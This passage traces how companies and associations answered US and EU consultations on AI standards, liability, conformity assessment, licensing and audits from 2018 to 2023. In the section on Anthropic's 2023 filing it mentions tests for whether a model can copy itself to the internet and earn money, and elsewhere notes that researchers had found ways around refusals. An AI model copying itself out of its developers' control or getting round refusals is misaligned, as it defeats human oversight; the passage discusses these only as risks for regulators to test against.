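Other associations supported a federal framework, provided it helped business. Business Roundtable (2019), which represents chief executives, wanted one that would "spur further innovation". The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre, C_TEC (2021), said it had continued to advocate for an AI risk framework and supported NIST's plan for a voluntary one. The Chamber could do so without changing its 2016 view that fears of rogue AI were a misunderstanding, because the framework would be a guide to ordinary business risks.

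Companies still disagreed about how much NIST should do. Google asked it to promote shared definitions and asked the government to develop datasets for testing models. Microsoft also wanted NIST to work on tools, but said the agency should work through existing standards bodies, especially international ones, rather than become one itself. Microsoft thought most sector-specific standards were premature. But it wrote that society and governments, not engineers, should define ethical norms for the world through law and policy.

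Most filers agreed that the amount of scrutiny an AI system receives should depend on its use. Google contrasted a system that allocates restaurant tables with one that advises on parole. A detailed explanation may not matter to an unhappy diner, who can go elsewhere, but a prisoner has no such option and needs a much better explanation. The same reasoning leads to risk tiers, which set stricter rules for higher-stakes uses. Tiers work less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know how customers will use it.

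For critical applications, Google suggested safety certification marks like the CE mark on electrical goods in Europe. Companies would normally assess themselves, and sector regulators could ask for documents and run independent checks if concerns arose. This went further than Google's 2016 position, which relied on best practices and self-regulatory bodies. It was still well short of licensing, because a regulator would usually see the evidence only after the product was on sale.

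The firmer requests in the 2018 docket came from people who would use or check the systems. According to NSCAI, the American College of Radiology wanted the federal government to require or support processes to ensure that medical algorithms are safe and effective, followed by monitoring in clinics. HealthITNow, a health technology coalition, proposed third-party certification of AI test facilities. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, wanted more attention to audits.

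A voluntary standard can also gain legal force later. Google (2021) pointed out that under the European Commission's draft AI Act, a company could use certification to international standards to show that it had met a legal requirement. Companies therefore had a practical reason to help write standards while compliance was still voluntary.

### Google's argument on liability

If governments act mainly after harm occurs, the rules on who pays for it matter more. Microsoft and ITI said almost nothing about those rules in 2018. Google's white paper contains the fullest industry statement on them, which is three pages long.

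Google argued that a person or organisation must always be responsible for AI systems within their "design or control". It opposed giving AI legal personhood, partly because bad actors could use a machine to shield themselves from lawsuits. In Google's view, companies that buy AI would remain responsible for the decisions they make with it, while suppliers should explain its risks and limits but might not be able to see everything their customers do with it.

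If a supplier warned a hospital that its scan-reading system performs badly on children and the hospital used it on them anyway, most of the responsibility would fall on the hospital. If the supplier knew about the weakness and hid it, the supplier would be the natural defendant. On this view, responsibility often falls on whoever controls how the system is used, but the developer still bears some of it.

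Google thought existing law on contracts, negligence, consumer protection and crime could mostly handle such cases. Courts already sort out blame among the many firms that help make a car. Google conceded that some harms might have so many causes that nobody could reliably assign blame for them.

The European Commission was then considering several ways to help victims, and Google objected to the main ones. One would count stand-alone software as a product and so bring it under strict liability. Google argued that people could then have to pay for problems they had not known about and could not influence, and that this would discourage innovation. Another was joint liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of several responsible companies. Google said victims would go after the richest company, so small suppliers would have less reason to be careful.

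The objection to strict liability is weaker than it appears. Google explains in its own endnote that, under the European product liability law of the time, a victim still had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A developer whose sound product passed along someone else's error would have had a defence. The point about joint liability is better, although a large company that expects to pay for its suppliers' mistakes has a reason to choose suppliers carefully and to recover the money from them by contract.

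Google opposed any change to general liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. It preferred to fill gaps sector by sector. If Europe wanted strict liability for AI that determines medical treatment, for instance, it could amend the rules on medical devices. Google was also open to compulsory insurance, and to caps on liability where the fear of lawsuits might hold back useful products.

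The biggest gap is in Google's last condition, that any system should excuse those who can show they did not directly cause a "reasonably foreseeable" harm. As the Johns Hopkins laboratory had observed in 2016, AI may behave in ways its makers could not foresee. If the hospital could not have foreseen the error either, an injured patient might have nobody to sue.

Other groups, like Google, directed attention to the user. According to NSCAI, the Center for Data Innovation asked the government to reconsider the idea that the creator of an AI system, and not its users, is to blame for the system's errors. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, held that institutions should be held responsible for decisions they make with algorithms even if they cannot explain how the algorithms work.

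### Where catastrophic risk appeared

OpenAI is the main exception among the developers. According to NSCAI, OpenAI's first request in 2018 was for the government to prioritise investment in AI safety research. It also wanted officials to consider "dual use", the potential for both helpful and harmful uses, when measuring AI progress.

OpenAI (2019) told NIST that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. It wanted assurance that "increasingly powerful systems" would follow the human values given to them, and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It accepted that some standards can apply to finished products, but suspected that developers would have to use many safety techniques while building the system.

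OpenAI proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" at NIST, with computers for assessing systems, a small robotics laboratory, and a set of software tests open to everyone. Some of the tests would check whether an AI agent could learn its task in a hazardous virtual world without causing damage. A company might run such tests before using an agent in a factory. OpenAI did not ask the government to require anyone to use the testbed, and did not mention mass casualties or extinction.

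OpenAI also wanted standards for forecasting AI progress. It said a good forecast gives an unambiguous event, a date and a probability, so that others can score it afterwards. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's example was a forecast giving a 5% chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be Syria's president before 2020. Assad remained president, so the forecast scored 0.05², or 0.0025. If he had left office, it would have scored 0.9025.

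The table gives the passage in each filing, and in Google's white paper, that comes closest to catastrophic or loss-of-control risk.

| Document | Closest passage | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | Systems that can hide changes they make to themselves are easier to manipulate | Passing mention of "redress" |
| ITI, 2018 | None | Silent |
| Google, white paper | Irrevocable harm from contentious uses, such as a new kind of weapon | Existing law mostly suffices |
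| Google, 2019 | None | Silent |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Keeping increasingly powerful systems to human values | Silent |
| Google, 2021 | None | General call for accountability along the AI supply chain |

Google's white paper also uses the word "existential", but only in passing, to describe the most extreme ethical questions raised by earlier technologies. Its passage on contentious uses is more substantial. Google wrote that letting companies set the rules alone would be undemocratic, and that the final decision rests with government. It proposed no specific rule but promised to say more later.

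The agencies' questions don't fully explain the silence elsewhere, since OpenAI answered the same 2019 request as Google and raised its concerns. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* also lists the long-term risk groups FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Lack of space is not a good explanation either, since Google's 2019 filing was 13 pages long.

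Researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) told NIST that they were focusing on three broad categories of risk, including global catastrophes. Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to approach AI safety researchers directly. In the same docket, Google recommended that NIST focus its framework on "risks that can be effectively estimated and mitigated". This advice is sensible for a company managing a loan system, but it tends to exclude catastrophic risks, which are hard to estimate because they have not happened yet. Google added that society's "biggest risk" would be failing to encourage responsible use of AI.

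This was a small shift for Google, which in 2016 had already wanted to deal with nearer-term problems first. Microsoft's filings narrowed more, from unforeseen failures in general to threats to public trust, although Microsoft had not discussed catastrophe in 2016 either.

### The NIST framework

NIST released its draft plan on standards in July 2019. infoDOCKET's *Artificial Intelligence NIST Releases* (2019) reports the plan's four recommendations: better coordination among agencies, research on trustworthiness, more public-private partnerships, and work with other countries. All four were compatible with what Google and Microsoft had requested. The research plan, updated in June 2019, kept most of the 2016 version and also added a strategy on public-private partnerships.

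Google had advised NIST to structure the risk framework like the agency's earlier cybersecurity and privacy guides, which were also voluntary. NIST published a first draft in early 2022 and took comments until 29 April. *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022), from the law firm Covington, describes the draft as voluntary, risk-based guidance on designing, developing and deploying AI.

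NIST released the finished framework in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Most of the advice it drew on came from a period when companies discussed AI one application at a time, but the framework remained a common reference. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists it among the risk frameworks that filers cited when NIST asked how to secure AI agents.

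## 2020 to 2022: European consultations on high-risk AI and liability

While the US government was working on voluntary standards, the European Commission asked the public about binding law. In February 2020 it published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options before a law exists, and proposed mandatory rules for "high-risk" AI. In 2021 it asked for views on the text of its proposed AI Act, and that October it opened a consultation on who should pay when AI causes harm. Most companies that commented accepted some regulation but tried to limit which systems it would cover and which companies would have to comply.

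### Who answered the White Paper

The survey that accompanied the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was open from 19 February to 14 June. It covered support for AI development, options for regulation, and safety and liability.

To study organisations based in the EU, Tallberg and colleagues excluded unidentified responses, along with 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, companies and business associations sent 201 (40%), NGOs and consumer organisations 109, and academic institutions 85. Only 52 of the 201 business respondents worked in technology, and the rest were in other sectors, such as consulting and manufacturing.

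In the Commission's tally, 42% of all respondents wanted new legislation, 33% thought existing law might need changes, and 3% thought existing law was sufficient. Science|Business, a news outlet covering research policy, reported that a slim majority of the companies wanted new legislation for high-risk applications. About 61% of all respondents supported revising the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products.

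### Two attempts to measure the answers

Tallberg and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers, which ran from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Six questions asked about worries, such as whether AI might endanger safety or discriminate, and six asked about possible mandatory requirements, including human oversight and good training data. The researchers averaged each respondent's answers within each set.

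| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business respondents were less worried than other respondents and wanted looser rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology firms rated them 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Business and other respondents differed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

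These scores probably overstate business support for regulation, because the questions did not specify how many systems the requirements would cover. A company could rate human oversight "very important" and then argue in its position paper that almost none of its products should need it.

The position papers are better evidence on that point. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) coded 408 of them for the Commission, along with 6,667 free-text answers to the survey, in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They recorded no more than three central points from each paper, so their counts are minimums. At least 31% of business papers broadly agreed with the proposed requirements. The most common complaint, in at least 74 papers from all kinds of respondents, was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement.

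### What counts as high-risk

The White Paper proposed treating an AI system as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use also created significant risks. Software that diagnoses cancer would probably qualify, but software that books hospital appointments would not. The Commission also wanted some uses, such as recruitment, to count as high-risk in any sector.

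DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association whose members included Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook (now Meta), largely agreed with this approach but wanted it narrower. It pointed out that the definition was circular, since it called a use high-risk if significant risks were likely to arise from it. It asked officials to consider the likelihood of a harm as well as its severity, and to count the benefits lost if nobody used the AI. It also wanted to exclude "immaterial damages", a legal category that can include emotional distress, because it thought assessing them was too subjective.

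In *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, Google accepted that some uses need extra safeguards but asked for a more nuanced definition of high-risk AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2020) objected to the whole approach, accusing the Commission of embracing the precautionary principle, which lets governments restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it is harmful.

Other respondents thought two categories were too few. At least six position papers preferred a five-level scale from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which would fully or partly ban systems at the top level. The European Commission used four levels when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) describes them as running from non-high to unacceptable risk. The proposal also replaced the two tests with a list of high-risk uses, including hiring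 and exam grading, and added AI safety components in certain regulated products.

The list made the rules easier to predict, but companies then disputed what counted as AI. The Commission received 304 responses to the proposal by 6 August 2021, which Tech Monitor described as far more than other technology bills had attracted. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), seven national AI associations complained that the proposal's definition of AI would cover almost any software. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) made the same objection but welcomed the risk-based approach. CIPL (2021), a policy centre funded partly by member companies, wanted the law to regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology itself.

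A broad definition matters less than these filings suggest, because the strict requirements would apply to ordinary software only if its use was also high-risk. The objection is stronger for simple programs in fields listed as high-risk, since the same requirements could apply to a recruiter's ten-line scoring formula and a large neural network.

### Checking a system before sale

The White Paper also proposed a conformity assessment, which is a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Depending on the product, EU law lets the manufacturer do the check itself or requires a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. Mandatory outside certification has a similar effect to licensing, because a developer that fails cannot sell its product, but the certifier is often a private company.

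DIGITALEUROPE wanted new assessments only where there was a serious risk to health and safety, with companies carrying them out themselves. As an alternative, it proposed voluntary certification of a company's development process. Because software changes constantly, this would spare a certified developer from having each new version assessed again. The proposal's weakness is that a well-run process can still produce a dangerous product.

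The US Chamber of Commerce told the Commission that assessment would be a "significant bottleneck" and that smaller companies might avoid high-risk fields or launch products elsewhere. It preferred the American approach, and Razis (2020), then at the Chamber, wrote that the organization "strongly endorses" the White House's draft guidance, which told agencies to consider alternatives to regulation.

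Supporters of independent assessment argued that a company has an obvious interest in passing its own product. PICUM, an NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants, told the Commission that a trusted outsider must judge compliance. In the free-text answers on compliance, at least 32 respondents favoured independent assessment. Some were NGOs that had coordinated their replies, but others were carmakers, which are already subject to outside approval.

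Renda and colleagues estimated that outside certification would cost €16,800 to €23,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, or roughly 10% to 14% of the development cost. A company could instead set up a certified quality management system for €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. That would make little sense for a start-up with one product, but a company with 50 products would pay only €3,860 to €6,600 per product for the setup. These estimates support the Chamber's point about small companies better than any claim that large developers couldn't afford to comply. The researchers also found that qualified notified bodies were in extremely short supply, so the warning about a bottleneck was reasonable.

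The Commission's 2021 proposal gave industry much of what it had wanted. It let developers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves and required outside assessment mainly for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and for products that already needed it, such as many medical devices.

In 2020, OpenAI proposed an international governance structure, with a committee of experts and a permanent secretariat, that would continuously measure AI systems and carry out "spot checks". The plan resembled a public testing facility that OpenAI had proposed to NIST a year earlier. Many business respondents were wary of new institutions, and 8% of the business associations' position papers opposed creating one.

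### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model

The proposed Act assigned most duties to the "provider", usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market for an intended purpose. This works for a cancer-screening program, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, to rank job applicants. The firm knows the job, the applicants and whether a person reviews the ranking, while OpenAI knows much more about the training data and can change the model. If the firm bore every duty, it would have to document data it had never seen, but if OpenAI did, it would have to prepare the model for hiring, exams, lending and every other listed use, even though many customers might only want help writing advertisements.

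Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use, according to the TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). In 2020, DIGITALEUROPE had wanted both developers and deployers to assess risks, but it had also asked for special care where a company supplies AI over the internet, because the supplier does not control how customers use it.

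OpenAI made its case privately. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September it sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission and in member states, which TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, but had capabilities that customers could put to high-risk uses. It worried that the AI Act might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

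The paper also contained narrower requests:

- **Realistic output:** OpenAI wanted to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human-made. It thought labelling was enough.
- **Hiring and education:** It wanted to exempt limited uses, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review.
- **Safety updates:** It wanted to be able to fix a system quickly without waiting for a new assessment.

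The request about updates is the most persuasive, because a rule that delays a safety fix can make people less safe. The argument about control is weaker. OpenAI wrote in the same paper that it banned especially risky uses and monitored and audited customers' applications, which would give it at least some control over how people used its model.

Perrigo reported that the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment on realistic output and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, though it included some separate duties for their developers. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. The documents show that OpenAI had access to officials, but they don't show that its paper changed the law, because larger companies were asking for much the same thing. OpenAI told TIME that it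 had written the paper at policymakers' request.

TIME contrasted the paper with the public calls for regulation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was making by 2023. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company can want tight control of much more powerful future systems and still think GPT-3 doesn't need it. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made the better criticism that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

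### Liability after an accident

Suppose a courier company's delivery robot fails to stop on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg, causing €40,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The courier bought the robot from a manufacturer, and its AI has updated itself several times since the purchase. Nobody can work out why the robot failed to stop.

If the pedestrian sues the courier, the result depends on the liability rule:

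| Rule | What the pedestrian must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The injury, the courier's carelessness, and that the carelessness caused the injury | The pedestrian probably gets nothing |
| Reversed burden of proof | The injury and the robot's part in it | The courier pays €40,000 unless it proves that it took proper care |
| Strict liability | The injury and that the robot caused it | The courier pays €40,000, however careful it was |

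The pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without proving carelessness, but would have to prove that the robot was defective, which is hard when nobody can explain the failure.

DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps" in existing law. It argued that the Product Liability Directive had worked for over 30 years and that the Commission should collect real cases in which the rules had failed before changing them. It said companies should be liable only for circumstances they could influence, and that reversing the burden of proof might require a producer to prove its innocence without knowing how the injured person had used the product. CCIA Europe told the Commission that strict liability would discourage innovation and raise development costs, and other respondents expected higher insurance premiums.

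Consumer representatives asked for a reversed burden of proof. The usual argument is that the company has the system's logs and understands its design, while the injured person does not. In the case of the courier's robot, this argument is better than DIGITALEUROPE's worry about unknown use, because the pedestrian never used the robot and the courier could have insured itself against such accidents. The worry is more serious when a customer has modified a product or ignored its instructions.

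DIGITALEUROPE was open to exceptions. It would consider strict liability for death or injury in public places, where the victim has no contract with the company, as in the robot accident. It would also consider shifting the burden of proof in high-risk cases if proof was unreasonably hard for the victim, as long as the producer could defend itself by showing it had followed the safety rules.

The disagreement was between business and almost everyone else. Renda and colleagues found at least eight position papers in which respondents considered existing liability rules sufficient, and at least seven of these came from business associations and large companies. Those two groups also sent at least five of the six or more papers expressing scepticism about strict liability. These numbers are small, and in many more contributions, respondents of every type supported matching liability to risk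 and holding other parties liable as well as the producer.

### The liability consultation and two proposed directives

The European Commission planned to follow the AI Act with separate liability rules. Its consultation on those rules ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 and received 233 responses to the AI questions. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions overwhelmingly wanted EU action to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. Larger businesses agreed that uncertainty about liability was a problem but asked for targeted measures that would not limit innovation.

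In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One, a revised Product Liability Directive, would explicitly count software, including AI, as a product. The pedestrian could then sue the company that made the robot's software without proving carelessness, and a court could presume a defect if technical complexity made proving one excessively difficult. Google had opposed this extension of strict liability to stand-alone software in its earlier white paper.

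The AI Liability Directive was more cautious and kept fault as the basis of a claim. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. For example, if a pedestrian hit by a courier's robot proved that the courier had ignored the manufacturer's safety instructions, the court could presume that this was why the robot failed to stop, and the courier could try to prove otherwise. The presumption would not help a pedestrian who could not show fault.

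BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought this required too much of victims. It complained that consumers would be better protected when a lawnmower shredded their shoes than when a credit-scoring system discriminated against them. The gap is real, because the product liability rules cover physical injury and damaged property but not unfair treatment by itself. The revised product liability law eventually passed, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

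### Catastrophic risk in the European responses

The Commission's six questions about concerns covered safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable decisions, compensation and inaccuracy. None was about mass casualties or loss of human control, so the scores Tallberg and colleagues calculated cannot measure concern about either.

The Commission also asked an open question about which AI use worried respondents most. In their answers, 41 named applications related to autonomous weapons, 34 named biometric identification, and 28 named critical infrastructure such as electricity, water or nuclear power. Weapons and infrastructure are the closest of these to catastrophic risk, although respondents who named power stations may have been thinking of ordinary blackouts. The AI Act, which the Commission later proposed, excludes military systems, so the most common of these worries fell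 largely outside it.

Industry associations wrote about risk in terms of particular products and uses. DIGITALEUROPE advised weighing likelihood as well as severity, and Google advised NIST in 2021 to focus on risks that can be estimated. Both approaches tend to leave out unprecedented disasters.

Groups that study extreme risks also took part, but they adopted the Commission's language of trust. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the Commission's effort to create an "ecosystem of trust". GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* warned that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust that Europe's AI industry needed to grow.

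The safety measures OpenAI described to EU officials in 2022 also dealt mostly with everyday misuse, such as making images of specific people. OpenAI discussed a risk closer to catastrophic at a meeting with the Commission in March 2023, four months after it launched ChatGPT. According to the official record, which TIME obtained, OpenAI said it could adjust an AI's instructions to make it refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had already found ways around such refusals.

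## 2023: calls for licensing, audits and testing before release

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, NTIA asked how companies could show outsiders that their AI systems were safe, legal and effective. Its Federal Register notice covered audits, certification and licensing, and set a 12 June deadline for comments. Anthropic submitted a plan for handling models that might design weapons or copy themselves across the internet. OpenAI wrote of "significant risks to public safety". Both companies supported binding rules for the most capable models, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had asked NIST for a voluntary testing facility.

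Most companies did not go that far. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* counts 52 corporations and 31 industry groups among the filers. It found that 20 corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based" for the regulation they discussed, and that only Imbue, an AI company that also filed a comment, opposed the idea. Individuals had other priorities instead. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's full account of the docket, says that nearly half of them objected to AI companies training on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Another common worry was that malicious people would use AI for destructive ends.

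OSTP opened its own request, on a national AI strategy, while NTIA's was still running. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) that so many agencies were asking about AI that businesses found it hard to get important information across. A company could also divide its case between NTIA and OSTP, so its silence on a topic in one docket is weaker evidence than it would be if only one agency had asked.

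### Anthropic's plan for testing and registration

Anthropic's 21-page *AI Accountability Policy Comment* contains the most detailed proposal. The company began by calling the state of testing "an incomplete patchwork". One standard set of multiple-choice questions for measuring social bias took seven PhD students and a professor six months to build. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, has a different problem, because testers' failure to get dangerous information out of a model doesn't prove that nobody else could.

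Anthropic therefore wanted the government to fund research on evaluations, probably through NIST. It also wanted a rule requiring companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public. It was most interested in tests for dangerous capabilities, which might check whether a model can upload itself to the internet and earn money, design a weapon, launch a cyberattack, or change the beliefs of a varied group of people. These tests look for things a model can do whether or not anyone wants it to, unlike the tests that companies had described to NIST a few years earlier.

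The research would then support a risk threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability that triggers stricter treatment. Suppose a developer plans to train a very large model. Under Anthropic's proposals, roughly the following would happen:

1. Before training starts, the developer registers the run confidentially with its own country's government. It gives details such as the model's type and size, the total computing power, the expected completion date, the people responsible, and its plans for safety and for halting the run.
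2. Evaluators test the model during training, directly afterwards and again before release.
3. Outside red teams try to make it behave dangerously. The developer cannot release an advanced model without this step.
4. If the model falls below the risk threshold, someone verifies that it complies with existing safety standards, and the developer releases it.
5. If the model exceeds the threshold and the safeguards are not good enough, deployment stops. Regulators review the model, and the developer can release it only once there are appropriate safeguards.

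Anthropic suggested registering any training run that uses at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A run of that size would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second. Only a few developers could have considered one in 2023.

Elsewhere in the filing, the company argued that rules based mainly on computing power would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and it described 10^26 as a rough proxy to use until better tests existed. These positions are largely consistent, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a duty to register before training has to depend on something the developer knows in advance.

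Anthropic did not call any of this licensing, and registration by itself would not require approval. But a model above the threshold with weak safeguards could not go on sale until they were fixed, which is much like being refused a licence. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore tracking advanced AI chips, monitoring developers on site and taking enforcement action against those that break the rules.

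The plan had two large gaps. Anthropic left the threshold to future research and did not say who would decide whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. A model can also appear to fall below the threshold because the testers missed something, which Anthropic had admitted could happen.

Anthropic allowed for the immaturity of testing partly by asking that good outside red teams exist before the government made them a condition of release, because nearly all the people with the necessary skills worked at AI companies. In the near term it wanted auditors and developers to treat the search for hidden capabilities as joint research "rather than a compliance exercise". This approach is sensible, but Anthropic gave no dates, so a government could fund the research, as nearly everyone in the docket wanted, and never impose the mandate.

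### OpenAI and licences for future models

Much of OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes what the company was already doing. OpenAI published a "system card" for each new system it deployed, explaining how the system behaved, what risks it posed and what OpenAI had done about them. It had published two so far, for the language model GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI preferred to describe the whole system because a model's effects also depend on things like usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

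OpenAI's red teams included its own staff and outside experts, who got early access to systems in development. OpenAI then built automated tests, based partly on what the red teams found, to compare versions of a model before choosing which to release. The existing tests it listed measured how readily a model produced content such as erotic or hateful material. It said it was still exploring and building tests for dangerous capabilities.

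All of this was voluntary. OpenAI chose the outside testers and decided what to do about their findings. It thought independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models improved, but left open how to choose the assessors and what standards they should apply. OpenAI therefore committed to less on outside testing than Anthropic did.

OpenAI was more definite about licensing, supporting "registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". To keep the licence, it might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. OpenAI pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It also suggested licensing the companies that supply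 computing power, as another way to enforce the rules.

OpenAI supported licensing for "future generations" of models, not for GPT-4. Even so, this was a real change from the voluntary testbed of 2019.

OpenAI's account of system cards suggests that safety depends on access controls and monitoring as well as on the model. If that is right, showing that GPT-4 is safe is little evidence that an equally capable model without those protections is safe. Yet under OpenAI's wording of the proposed licence trigger, a rival that built such a model might not need a licence, because the model would be no more capable than one already shown to be safe.

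OpenAI still held this general view the following spring. Communications Daily (2024) reported that David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, said at an NTIA event that widespread foundation models needed a regulatory framework similar to those for nuclear reactors and home energy appliances. His two examples are regulated very differently, since a reactor needs a licence to run and an appliance has to meet a safety standard.

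### Google and Microsoft on a new regulator

Google and Microsoft, which had often given similar advice, disagreed about whether AI needed its own regulator. Google proposed what its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called a "hub-and-spoke model", according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. NIST, as the hub, would give other agencies technical guidance on managing AI risks. Those agencies, rather than a single AI regulator, would regulate AI in the fields they already knew.

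This was close to Google's position in 2016, when it wanted expert agencies to lead on particular uses. The reasoning is good for AI in medicine or banking, where a specialist regulator knows much more than a new AI department would. It works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon. That danger may exist before anyone uses the model in a particular industry, so it isn't obvious which existing agency would be responsible for it.

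Google accepted some outside scrutiny. Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability* reports that Google, in its 33-page filing, suggested independent risk assessments and documentation for companies that deploy high-risk systems. Google also asked policymakers to remove legal barriers to work on accountability. Search Engine Journal reported that Google saw value in audits and certifications but thought they would be hard to carry out because so many things affect an AI system's risks.

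Torres's summary of Microsoft's 16-page filing lists six recommendations, none of them for licensing. They include building on NIST's risk framework, enforcing existing law where companies apply AI, creating a public registry of high-risk systems, and adopting rules to help people recognise AI-generated content.

Microsoft made its case for licensing elsewhere. Its policy paper "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future" endorsed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal for a new agency, as MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI* reported. Microsoft argued that rules should get ahead of the risks because some developers would be malicious or ill-equipped to handle them. In July, Microsoft (2023) voluntarily committed to support "a licensing regime" for the secure development and deployment of highly capable models, and to keep its high-risk models "within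 human control".

Microsoft's support for licensing was close to a reversal, because licensing requires approval beforehand and in 2018 the company had praised "ex-post" regulation, which applies after the fact. The best argument that Microsoft was consistent is that the licence would apply only to a class of models that barely existed in 2018. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so the two companies' support for licensing should not count as two independent opinions.

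NTIA's questions do not explain why these companies' positions differed, since all of them could read the same questions and Google still preferred to rely on existing agencies.

### Trade associations and mandatory audits

The trade associations were much more sceptical of mandatory outside checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce expressed "strong apprehensions" about requiring third-party audits, since the methods were not yet standard and few people were qualified to do the work. For higher-risk uses, it accepted that developers might issue certificates explaining the standards they held themselves to. It favoured existing law and NIST's voluntary framework, and wanted Congress, before legislating on AI, to pass a national privacy law that would override state laws.

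The Chamber also wanted risk assessments to focus on "specific harm to individuals". This leaves little room for catastrophic risk, which is collective. NTIA had asked whether accountability measures could deal with collective harms, and the Chamber replied that companies already had strong legal and reputational reasons to avoid causing harm. That is true of ordinary accidents, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion of damage, it loses at most $1 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the other $49 billion.

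SIIA (2023), the Software & Information Industry Association, opposed "one-size-fits-all" mandates, including external audits and government approval before sale. It thought companies could assess most AI systems themselves, but accepted that the agency responsible for each field might require more for high-risk systems, including audits. It described the FDA's review of medical devices that use AI as perhaps the most robust government oversight of high-risk AI so far. The FDA must authorise these devices before companies can market them, so SIIA opposed requiring approval before sale for AI in general, but not in every case. It also wanted any federal AI law to override state laws.

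In its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA, which represents business software companies, asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Companies would assess their systems internally for risks such as bias, before launch and once a year afterwards. They would keep the results confidential, but regulators could ask for them during an investigation.

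BSA thought the audit system was "not mature enough" for mandatory third-party audits. Auditors had few agreed standards to apply and no professional body to police them, so a company could shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic agreed that testing was immature, but concluded the government should fund better tests and then require them.

BSA's point about lenient auditors is a good argument against letting companies choose their own auditors under vague rules, but it does little to support internal assessments, in which the company both chooses and employs the examiner. BSA argued more convincingly for confidentiality, saying that people look harder for faults when they don't expect to publish them. But confidentiality also means that outsiders may learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone and an investigation has begun.

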